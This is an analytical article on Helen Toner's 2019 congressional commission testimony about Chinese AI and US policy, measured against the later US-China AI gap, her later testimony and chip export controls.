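# Helen Toner's 2019 testimony on Chinese AI and US policy

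## The hearing, the witness and the public record

On 7 June 2019 Helen Toner, an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher at Georgetown University in Washington, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The testimony covered China's pursuit of AI and how the United States should respond. Toner argued that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, and that open research and foreign-born scientists are among the main American strengths in the field. Toner also argued that broad limits on access to AI research would slow American laboratories and drive researchers abroad, so the government should restrict only narrow targets and explain why.

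### The Commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. Each year the Commission reports its findings to Congress and recommends laws or administrative action. It belongs to the legislative branch but is not a congressional committee. According to the Commission's *About Us* page, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the House Speaker and the House minority leader each appoint three of the 12 members, who serve renewable two-year terms supported by a nonpartisan staff.

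A few weeks after the hearing, Toner described the Commission's outlook on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) records her belief that Congress had set up the Commission around the time China was joining the World Trade Organization, as a check on the risks of closer ties. At the June hearing, commissioners likewise wanted to know what could go wrong, and whether the United States should restrict or withdraw from some of its dealings with China.

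The hearing was the fifth of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2019 cycle and took up most of a Friday in a Senate office building. Nine witnesses sat on three panels, one each on AI, new materials and new energy. The agenda listed the AI panel first and scheduled it for 90 minutes.

### What the co-chairs feared

Commissioner Thea Lee and Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland led the hearing, and their remarks open the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Lee said the hearing grouped three very different fields because none was a mature industry, so the country that turned the research into products could disrupt the American economy. She also noted that many of the advances had military uses, and worried that they would give an adversary a way around superior conventional weapons.

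Lee's main evidence on AI was the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published the plan in July 2017. The plan called for China's AI industry to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020 and reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry producing more than 1 trillion yuan (about $151 billion) a year.

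Lee's other examples were industries that the United States had already partly lost. China had come to dominate the battery supply chain within two years, after a series of purchases of American battery makers, and had more nuclear reactors under construction than any other country. Chinese materials science had benefited from scientists trained in the United States, and Chinese firms were ready to commercialise discoveries that American taxpayers had helped to fund. Lee put part of the blame on weak US government support and on American companies that had outsourced key stages of production.

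Cleveland was concerned about military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking civilian companies and research to its armed forces. President Xi Jinping had chaired the body that coordinates the policy since 2017. Cleveland said the policy aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology, prepare the civilian economy for rapid mobilisation, and build up cyber and information warfare. The danger for the United States was that its universities and companies might become "unwitting partners", because a joint project with a civilian Chinese laboratory could end up serving the Chinese military.

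The policy's success in practice was less certain. Elsa Kania, the panel's specialist on the Chinese military, told the commissioners that the system was not yet seamless. She saw Xi's personal role as a sign that the policy had needed pressure from the top to overcome inertia.

### Toner and the other AI witnesses

Toner had earlier worked in San Francisco as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where she advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI. In that job she was in regular contact with AI researchers in university and company laboratories. She then spent about nine months of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

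In January 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown, with Toner as director of strategy. Its purpose was to study what new technologies mean for national security, beginning with AI. Part of the money came from Toner's former employer: Open Philanthropy gave $55 million, its largest grant up to then. (The podcast that interviewed Toner disclosed that the same donor supported 80,000 Hours, and the interview is a friendly one.)

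CSET was five months old at the time of the hearing and had not yet released any research. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that she prepared by reading colleagues' first and second drafts and borrowing their answers. Her written statement refers the commissioners to forthcoming CSET work on immigration and the strategic value of data, so they had to take part of the analysis on those two subjects on trust.

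Two other witnesses shared the AI panel. Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who published a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, compared the two countries' capabilities and concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States. Kania, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the Chinese military's plans for AI and warned against dismissing them.

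The three knew one another's work well. Kania also held a research fellowship at CSET. Ding worked at the Oxford centre that had hosted Toner, and the previous November the two had written a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Remco Zwetsloot against treating AI as an arms race. In its notice of the hearing, CSET presented all three as its own. Their agreement on the value of openness and foreign talent therefore carries less weight than it would among strangers. However, Kania openly disputed Toner's view that AI played only a small part in China's repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region.

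### AI as a general-purpose technology

Toner began her spoken statement by explaining what AI is, because she thought policymakers tended to talk about it as a single capability. AI is an umbrella term for many ways of getting computers to do things that seem intelligent. In the older approach, programmers wrote the rules by hand, as they did for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In machine learning, which took off around 2012, the computer learns from examples. A programmer gives it many inputs, such as photographs, with the right outputs, such as labels for what the photographs show, and it uses statistics to learn the connection. Toner's examples of the results, given more than three years before ChatGPT was released, were Siri, film recommendations, medical imaging and Google Search, each of which came out of a different branch of research.

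Toner's case depends on a distinction between general-purpose and dual-use technologies. A general-purpose technology, a concept from economics, can affect every sector of the economy. (Toner shortened it to "GPT", which now suggests a language model.) Electricity is the standard example. Besides artificial light, it made possible telecommunications, modern farming and lifts, which in turn allowed high-rise buildings. A dual-use technology, such as nuclear energy or rocketry, has major military and civilian uses.

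Electricity has military uses too, so the difference is one of proportion. Weapons are a large part of what rocketry is for, so a government that restricts access to rocket research mostly affects the weapons work it means to restrict. Military uses are a small part of what AI can do, so restricting AI research in general would mostly restrict work on things like translation, health care and transport.

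The line between dual-use and general-purpose technologies is not sharp. Toner listed biotechnology as a typical dual-use technology, while Ding, on the same panel, said people had once hyped it as general-purpose. Calling AI general-purpose also does not settle what a government should do. Kania used the same term, and worried that because AI can improve so many weapons by amounts that are hard to measure, the American and Chinese armed forces may each overestimate the other and arm accordingly.

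Toner, though, considered AI's breadth the most important point. When Wiblin and Harris asked what she had most wanted the commissioners to remember, she said that they would make mistakes if they treated AI as a "widget" to lock up inside American borders. She also suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a sentence still makes sense, a test she thought came from the law professor Ryan Calo. A proposal to keep advanced statistics out of foreign hands, for example, sounds odd. The test works less well for a particular trained system or a sensitive dataset, and Toner accepted in the same conversation that governments can and do control specific pieces of military software.

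### The seven recommendations

Toner closed the written statement with three specific measures for Congress:

1. Improve the immigration options for AI researchers and engineers.
2. Fund the work on AI standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.
3. Spend more on basic AI research.

Four general suggestions followed, meant to guide any other action on AI:

1. Put liberal democratic values first, in deeds as well as words.
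2. Keep the United States attractive to researchers as a place to live and work.
3. Where restrictions are necessary, target them narrowly and explain the reasons.
4. Where possible, give researchers information instead of restricting them.

All three specific measures would build up American capacity without denying China anything. Restrictions come up only in the general list, as something to use sparingly. This was notable because the commission's job is to look for risks in dealing with China, and several commissioners pressed Toner on it.

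### The written and spoken record

Toner's testimony survives in three forms, all of them in the Commission's published transcript. The written statement runs to ten pages and follows themes that the Commission had sent in advance, which is why it also covers Chinese data-privacy law and technical standards. It is the only place where Toner sets out step by step why broad restrictions would backfire, and the only one that includes a three-part test for export controls, which Toner took from the China specialist Samm Sacks. (An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals.)

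The spoken statement is much shorter because Cleveland had asked each witness to stay within seven minutes. Toner used the time to explain AI and run through the recommendations, and left most of her reasoning in the written version.

The question-and-answer session best shows where Toner was unsure. Eight commissioners questioned the panel. Commissioner Kenneth Lewis asked how many Chinese students and researchers were working on AI in the United States, and Toner did not have a figure. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler asked whether the government should bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that take part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Toner at first would not give a yes or no, but when Fiedler persisted, she said that such a ban should probably be at the top of the list of possible responses. Nothing in her written statement corresponds to either exchange.

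Some of these exchanges were left unfinished. The panel ran over time, and Cleveland, who had asked no substantive questions, promised to send the witnesses her questions for the record. Toner also offered to follow up on Lewis's question. The published transcript contains no written replies. Its spoken parts also contain errors, such as "sited" for "cited", so the written statement is the safer source for Toner's exact words.

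On 26 June 2019 the Commission notified the leaders of both chambers that the hearing had taken place. One of the two was Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired a hearing with Toner as a witness nearly seven years later. In its November 2019 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019) listed the June hearing among the year's eight.

### Later appearances before Congress

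Toner served on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023. Congressional websites and hearing records list three appearances since then:

- 17 September 2024: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives".
- 7 May 2025: House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, "Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race".
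- 22 April 2026: full Senate Judiciary Committee, "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation".

The first of these is easy to miss because CSET (2026) left it out of a press release summarising Toner's earlier testimony, but the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) confirms it. It is included here as testimony to Congress, although its title suggests a focus on overseeing AI companies rather than on China. The other two hearings return to the subject of the 2019 testimony. The 2025 hearing was mainly about trade secrets, and the 2026 hearing was mainly about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

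Toner later testified in 2024 and 2025 as CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, and in 2026 as its interim executive director. In a footnote to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she explains that she adapted the text from the statement she had submitted to the House a year earlier. Passages that appear in both are therefore closer to one statement of her views than to two.

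There is no known public record of Toner briefing congressional staff between 2019 and 2021, though CSET says, without giving dates, that she has advised many senior policymakers.

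## How advanced Toner judged Chinese AI to be

Toner did not think China was about to take the lead in AI. At the hearing she said that China was clearly paying attention to AI, but that the indicators suggested it had "not yet had significant success". She relied on Kania's research for China's intentions and on Ding's for its results. Her advice depended on this judgment, because better visas and more basic research take years to produce results and would have been a weak answer to a rival about to take the lead.

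### Ding's figures and Kania's doubts

Ding complained that people used the term AI for anything from branches of mathematics to drone swarms, which made most comparisons of national strength meaningless. He compared the two countries piece by piece instead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission printed his main figures with his written statement:

| Measure | China | United States |
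|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Share of the wider AI workforce | 13% | 26% |
| Share of open-source AI software whose main developers live there | 13% | 66% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% fewer | 83% more |
| Share of AI patent applications that inventors also filed abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Share of world funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | 48% | 38% |

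China had published more AI papers than the United States since 2006, but the citation figures supported Ding's case by suggesting that China's papers were of lower quality. The talent figures depend on who counts as talent. The 2 percent comes from Element AI, a Canadian company that defined experts narrowly. The 13 percent comes from the research arm of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, which also counted people who could apply existing AI software without advancing the field. The open-source figures came from a Chinese government white paper, so they are hard to dismiss as American optimism.

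Ding also named areas of Chinese strength. In 2017 Chinese inventors published about 900 patents on facial recognition, while Americans filed fewer than 150.

Commissioner James Talent asked whether Ding and Kania disagreed, since Kania had described rapid Chinese progress on military AI. Both said they did not. Kania explained that military research is opaque and does not readily show up in patents and papers. She could document much activity, but its results were hard to judge. She also looked further ahead than Ding, saying that China could have a major advantage in talent in 10 or 20 years because its education ministry was expanding AI teaching.

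Ding's best military evidence was a count of patents that mentioned "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems. Between 2003 and 2015 the United States had about seven times as many as China. He conceded that armed forces do not patent many of their most important systems, though he thought their suppliers often patent the components. The count also ended four years before the hearing, so it would not include any recent surge.

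Commissioner Roy Kamphausen then asked Ding to argue against his own view. Ding said he could be wrong because new chips designed for AI might give latecomers an opening, or because China might put inventions to use faster than the United States even if Americans made more of them. He later rejected the idea that China was better at spreading technology, telling a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) that China was far from being a science and technology superpower by that measure.

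### The gap in 2026

The comparison is more direct now, because testers can give American and Chinese models the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many such tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure with a different method. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, with other models on the same tasks. From the results, it estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model is more likely to succeed the higher its ability is relative to the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5,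 the strongest model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions.

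Several estimates from 2026 make the gap look much smaller:

- Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) has Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.
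- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, puts it at around 3 percent in October.

A small percentage gap and a lag of several months can both be right, because scores bunch together near the top when a test becomes easy for every leading model. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 97.

The effect of the choice of measure was especially clear in the autumn. In late October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new Chinese model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm then revised the index, adding harder reasoning, realistic software and science tasks, and more unpublished questions. Qi (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that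 Kimi K3.1 Pro had dropped from fourth place to twelfth by early December. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, who runs an AI business in China, thought the new index was fairer because it tests whether a model can do long and difficult work.

Toner's 2019 judgment therefore no longer describes China, which is now the clear second power in AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American companies at the frontier. Chinese models can also be dangerous while still behind American ones. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had the earlier Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it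 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Ding's narrower conclusion, that China was not about to overtake the United States, has held for seven years, though some of his indicators have not held up. According to Caixin Global, Stanford credited China with 41 percent of the top AI papers, yet the best models are still American. Citations were apparently a weaker guide to who would build the leading systems than they seemed in 2019. Kania's forecast about talent covers 2029 to 2039, so it is too early to judge.

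Toner returned to the subject in 2023, while she was on OpenAI's board, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Jenny Xiao and Ding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned the Senate that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology. Chinese developers also worked under much tighter political and regulatory limits. They argued that China did not look ready to surge ahead even if new rules slowed American companies. China has not surged ahead since, although it has at times followed more closely than the article's title might suggest.

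### Whether there would be an inflection point

Commissioner Lee asked the panel whether an inflection point lay ahead and whether the United States would recognise it in time. Toner answered that there might be no such point. She suggested thinking of AI as the next wave of improvements in software, which had changed society and warfare enormously without any single sudden break. On this view, the most important AI issue for the Pentagon was how it bought software and stored its data, because later AI systems would depend on both.

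Ding distinguished research from commercial use. He said research can advance suddenly, as when deep neural networks raised image recognition accuracy from about 80 percent to above 90. Commercial effects usually come much later, and he put the delay at about 80 years for the steam engine and 40 for electricity. Kania said talent was the thing to watch.

Events since then have only partly supported Toner. AI progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Comparing AI with ordinary software would not have led anyone to expect such a sharp change.

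Lee, however, was asking about a moment when the United States would fall behind for good, and that has not happened. An American company introduced reasoning models, and American models kept their lead. Qi now expects a turning point favoring the United States. If AI systems begin to do much of the work of building their successors, the country with the best models could pull further ahead. That would be much closer to Lee's inflection point than to the steady improvement Toner described.

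### Data as "the new oil"

Toner thought it was wrong to compare data to oil, because a set of data is useful mainly for the task it describes, while a barrel of oil can power almost any engine. Many people in Washington in 2019, however, believed that China's huge population gave it an advantage in data. At an earlier U.S. House hearing, a speaker had called data a commodity and said China was on course to hold about 30 percent of the world's supply by 2030.

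Her example was shopping records. A machine-learning system can learn from millions of past purchases to predict what a customer will buy next, but those records contain almost nothing that would help it find a tumour in a scan or steer a car. The total amount of data in a country is therefore a poor predictor of how good its AI will be.

Commissioner Michael Wessel was more worried about theft. He cited the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer whose records followed patients over many years, and feared that driving data from companies like Waymo was similarly exposed. He thought the open American system left data almost unprotected. Kania shared his concern, particularly about health and genetic data, because a large collection could help China in medicine and biotechnology. But she agreed with Toner that people exaggerated China's general advantage and that the value of data depended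 on its use.

Toner told Wessel that the United States could hardly spend too much on defensive cybersecurity. She noted that adversaries had the same weakness, since Americans might also get inside their AI systems. Ding pointed out that Waymo produced much of its data by simulating millions of miles of driving. If simulation became more important, a country with plenty of computing power could make up for having fewer people to collect data from.

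Toner's main point has held up well, since China's larger population has not given it the best models. But the link between one dataset and one task is looser than in 2019, because large language models learn from vast mixes of text and computer code and can then do many jobs. Wessel's fear now also applies in a way that nobody on the panel discussed. A leading model's answers are valuable training data for its competitors, and Qi describes American companies trying to stop rivals from using them for distillation.

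### The missing discussion of computing power

The written statement treats skilled people and data as drivers of AI progress but has no section on computing power. The Commission's choice of themes may partly explain the omission. At the hearing, computing power came up mostly in Ding's remarks on simulated driving and AI chips. Toner mentioned it only in passing, citing Amazon's and Microsoft's bids for a Pentagon cloud contract as an example of the computing infrastructure the government would need.

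Computing power is the largest gap in Toner's account of what decides the competition. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that it is now the most significant American advantage, ahead of the models themselves. He estimated that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 percent. The extra capacity lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers.

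Computing power also fits the comparison with oil better than data does, because the same chips can train a translation system or a medical one. A government can also try to withhold it, as the United States later did with export controls on chips. But Qi credits Chinese developers with using more efficient designs and training methods to come close to the leading American models with far less computing power.

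### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Commissioner Lewis asked whether China's use of AI against the Uyghurs should affect American cooperation with China on AI. Toner said that people had somewhat overstated AI's role there, and that the Chinese Communist Party would like the world to think its technology was extremely sophisticated. In her view, the surveillance relied on widely available tools and many methods that were not sophisticated at all, and the abuses were happening because the party was willing to carry them out. She therefore thought that technology controls would not stop the abuses, and that any response should condemn or punish the abuses themselves. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) left out most of Toner's hedges when it reported this answer.

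Kania tried to object at once, but Cleveland moved the session on. When Kania got another chance, she said that surveillance technology was central to the repression. She said the systems caused real fear even where they were incomplete, and that an activist at Human Rights Watch had told her people in Xinjiang were afraid to speak. This is a serious objection to Toner's argument, because even a crude camera network can silence people who believe it works.

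Commissioner Fiedler asked about barring American investment in the surveillance companies. When Toner hesitated, he replied that everyone could see that the United States should sanction a cattle prod, but when the harm was less direct, people made intellectual arguments that did nothing for the victims. After he added the example of facial recognition, she came to accept a ban as a likely response. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Fiedler needed to show only that Americans should not help pay for the repression, not that a ban would end it. Toner's argument about political will does not answer his point about American money.

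Four months later, in October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, citing the repression in Xinjiang. They included the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. The listing did not stop Americans from investing in them. In December 2021 the Treasury Department barred Americans from buying SenseTime's publicly traded securities, the step Fiedler had asked about, and within days it did the same for Megvii and seven other companies.

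These measures had named targets and a human rights rationale, as Toner had urged in her opening statement, where she predicted that AI researchers would support such action. A wider limit on investment followed in 2023, which CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* describes as an executive order restricting American private equity and venture capital in Chinese technology.

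## Open research and when to restrict it

In her 2019 written statement, Toner argued that broadly restricting access to American AI research, whatever its intended use, would probably weaken the United States. She called the impulse to close off research natural, especially for policymakers thinking of nuclear energy or rocketry.

### The argument and its premises

Toner's argument has four premises:

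1. Military uses are a small part of what AI can do.
2. Open publishing speeds up research.
3. AI researchers can easily move abroad.
4. Most of what a foreign visitor could take home is already public.

Toner supported the second premise by pointing out that laboratories could quickly test and build on each other's published results. Researchers in different countries could work together, people who changed jobs settled in faster, and beginners could teach themselves online. She supported the third by noting that Canada and the United Kingdom were already recruiting AI talent, and that Chinese and Russian researchers in the United States could go home. She thought even patriotic Americans might leave, because AI is not mainly a military technology and they might see no good reason for the rules.

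A broad restriction would therefore slow research in American universities and companies, which would lose standing and market share. Some of their researchers would then move abroad, slowing the work further. The restriction would add little security, because most of the affected work would be civilian and a rival could already read much of it.

Open publishing speeds up Chinese research too, so it helps the United States compete only if Americans gain more from it than the Chinese do. Toner did not list this among the argument's assumptions. Her reasons for believing it were that the best researchers wanted to work in the United States and that the world's AI developers relied on American software.

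### The commissioners' objections

Commissioner Talent challenged the fourth premise. He accepted that openness was an American strength, but feared that China would let the United States pay for the basic technology and then steal it. Toner shared the concern but thought AI was harder to steal than other technologies. She said a Chinese researcher who learned the formula for a new rocket fuel could take it home and use it immediately, but nobody could take home the strength of Google or Microsoft in the same way. When Commissioner Lewis asked about Chinese students, she said it was not obvious that they would learn anything they could not find online in China. She made an exception for weapons and other defence systems.

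Commissioner Fiedler objected to the first premise. He agreed that governments had generally failed to regulate science, but said they still had to decide which applications of a general-purpose technology to stop from spreading. This is close to Toner's advice to target restrictions narrowly. Fiedler also warned that AI could soon help weaker opponents fight the United States by unconventional means. That points to a weakness in the premise, because a small share of AI's uses could account for a large share of its danger. The discussion turned to Xinjiang before Toner could respond.

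Commissioner Kamphausen questioned whether what is good for American AI companies is good for the United States. He said the companies are global and are not national champions as some Chinese companies are. Toner replied that American political and commercial conditions had made them successful. She also thought people had read too much into Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google was still working with the Pentagon's research agency on detecting faked video and designing chips, and Google and Facebook were helping the Census Bureau guard against disinformation.

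Her examples show that the companies were willing to work with the government, but not that the benefits of the companies' research stay in the United States, which was Kamphausen's point.

### The Microsoft grants

Toner's main evidence that joint research with China was harmless came from Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. In December 2018 it announced 40 grants for joint projects with academics. According to Microsoft Research Asia's *MSRA Collaborative Research 2019 Grant Awards Announcement* (2018), the recipients came from 26 universities and institutes. Toner counted 23 grants to Chinese institutions and described the first five in alphabetical order of author:

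- AI for rehabilitation
- answering questions in conversation
- picking out objects in video
- machine translation
- system architecture

She concluded that the typical US-China project made a small improvement to a basic problem in machine learning.

Alphabetical order is a fair way to choose, since it has nothing to do with a project's subject, but five is a small sample. If five of the 23 projects had been militarily sensitive, a random sample of five would have missed all of them about a quarter of the time. The chance of missing them all falls below one in 20 only if at least ten of the 23 were sensitive. The sample therefore makes it unlikely that close to half of the projects were sensitive, but it cannot show that sensitive projects were rare.

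The topics are also ambiguous, since software that picks out objects in video could be useful for surveillance or drones as well as film editing. And a company is unlikely to include its most controversial work in a public list of grants.

Kania's written statement, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published with Toner's, cites an April 2019 *Financial Times* report that Microsoft had worked on AI with a Chinese military university. One such case does not disprove Toner's claim about the typical project, but it shows why a list of topics is not enough, since the same image recognition paper is more worrying when a partner answers to the Chinese military. Kania also told the commissioners that, by one estimate, China had sent several thousand military scientists to study abroad, some of them in AI.

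Toner advised giving researchers information where possible instead of restricting them. She wanted the government to tell them about links between Chinese research institutes and the Chinese state, which a professor in California could easily miss. This would help researchers who do not know who their partners are, but it would not stop those who know and carry on, so the government would still need targeted restrictions on some institutions.

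### American software and Chinese models

Toner's most original reply to Talent was about TensorFlow and PyTorch, by far the most widely used software for building AI. Google had made TensorFlow and Facebook had made PyTorch, and both companies gave them away. Toner said their worldwide use strengthened the two companies and the United States through network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. If most researchers write their code in PyTorch, for example, newcomers have a reason to learn it, and Facebook can hire people who already know its tools.

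But she went too far in saying that researchers could not use the platforms for their own benefit. Anyone can use PyTorch to build a model that competes with American ones. Free software can give its maker influence over how people work, but little power to stop them. Kania added that the Chinese government was launching its own open platforms for medical AI, self-driving vehicles and smart cities.

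Chinese companies have since tried something similar with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), published in November, presents the results of two House committees' investigation into American companies that build these models into their consumer products. The investigation began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

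If the worldwide use of PyTorch gives the United States influence, the use of Chinese models must give China some too. That influence is limited in a similar way, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers even if the Chinese developer objects.

A model, however, can reflect its maker's opinions in a way that a programming tool does not. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described one test in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the record of its hearing on trade secrets. His laboratory gave AI models 400 foreign-policy scenarios, and DeepSeek's model tended to recommend escalation and was biased against the United States and Britain. Toner was therefore right in her platform argument that being widely used is valuable, but the United States will keep that advantage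 only if American companies keep offering something people want to adopt.

### What leading laboratories still publish

Toner told Lewis in 2019 that companies published almost all interesting advances in AI, and named Baidu and Tencent as well as the large American companies. In her later testimony, she described a much more secretive industry. In 2026 she listed the "algorithmic secrets" that leading companies keep to themselves, including the design of their models, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. The companies also protect their training data and, above all, their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

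An open-weight model is only partly open. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the House hearing that a company may release the weights but withhold the training method, the data and often the source code.

OpenAI and Anthropic still release versions of the goals they train their models to pursue, and the leading American companies have published policies on severe risks. The companies choose when and how to release results of safety and capability tests. Toner did not estimate what share of research remains private, but the companies withhold what a competitor would most want to know.

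Toner wrote in 2026 that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers or countries. Such a secret closely resembles the rocket-fuel formula she contrasted with AI in 2019, which badly weakens the fourth premise.

Talent's fear of theft also looks more justified. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee unrelated to the 2019 panel, of economic espionage for taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips.

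The second premise has held up better, though the leading companies have tested it in a way Toner did not expect. She worried that the government would restrict open research, but the companies themselves stopped sharing much of their work. American models have kept their lead, but nobody knows whether they would have improved faster if the companies had kept sharing their methods.

### Sacks's test for controls

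Toner accepted some controls. Her written statement included a three-part test that Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, had set out for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The first part is whether a technology is essential to military technology. Sacks defined "essential" narrowly. A product does not qualify just because armed forces use it or could use it, since the defence industry buys more and more ordinary commercial technology.

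Toner's replies to Talent and Lewis suggest two practical questions to ask alongside the first: whether outsiders can already get the item, and whether someone who took it could use it straight away. The table applies all three questions to a published paper on computer vision, an advanced AI chip and the unpublished weights of a leading model.

| Question | Vision paper | AI chip | Model weights |
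|---|---|---|---|
| Is it essential to military technology, in Sacks's narrow sense? | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Can outsiders already get it? | Yes, online | Only by buying, renting or smuggling it | No, unless they steal it |
| Could someone who took it use it straight away? | Only with skill and further work | Yes, though training a leading model takes very many | Yes, with enough computing power |

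The paper is the easy case. A control on it would burden American researchers and keep nothing from China.

The weights are almost the opposite. Toner called them the companies' "crown jewels" in 2026, because a thief would get the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The weights of a leading model probably fit in a file of several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out. Export controls do little to stop theft, so protecting the weights requires good security first.

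Chips are the most difficult case. They are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government has some chance of controlling them. But the same chip can run software for a hospital or a weapons laboratory, which makes it the kind of commercial product that Sacks wanted to keep out of the definition of "essential".

### Chip export controls

By May 2025 Toner firmly supported controls on chips. They were not among the five recommendations she read to the House subcommittee, but she raised them when Representative Hank Johnson asked why she was confident that China was not about to overtake the United States. She said that computing power was the biggest American advantage and that export controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of it, despite poor enforcement. She also wanted better enforcement of the controls on advanced chipmaking machines, which come from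 only a few allied countries.

Her main example was DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model alarmed Washington and made some people doubt that the controls worked. Toner said DeepSeek had trained the model on chips bought after the first controls of October 2022 and before the government closed the gap in those controls in 2023. The company could no longer buy those chips, and its chief executive had said that computing power was his greatest limitation.

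Jensen disagreed and called the controls futile so far, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). He said Chinese companies kept advancing through loopholes, third countries and subsidies, while American companies faced regulatory burdens and a shrinking market. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, later gave some support to Jensen's claim about Chinese companies in *China's Chip Smuggling is a Threat to America*. He cited estimates of tens of thousands to several hundred thousand illegally obtained chips, and added that Chinese companies were building data centres in countries such as Malaysia and using the chips there over the internet.

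Both Toner and Jensen have a point. Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but Toner's case depends on quantity, and China can still end up with far fewer chips than its companies want. The large American advantage in computing power is consistent with her view but does not prove it, because American companies have also spent far more on chips.

Toner still held this position in April 2026. *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, reports that Durbin asked her about President Trump's decision to sell American AI chips to China. Legis1's summary of the hearing quotes her as calling control over chips and computing power "really the best lever we have" in the competition.

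Her support for chip controls is consistent with her 2019 conclusion. The controls restrict a specific item and leave researchers free to publish, collaborate and move. Three of her four original premises concern publications, researchers and public knowledge, so they hardly apply to chips.

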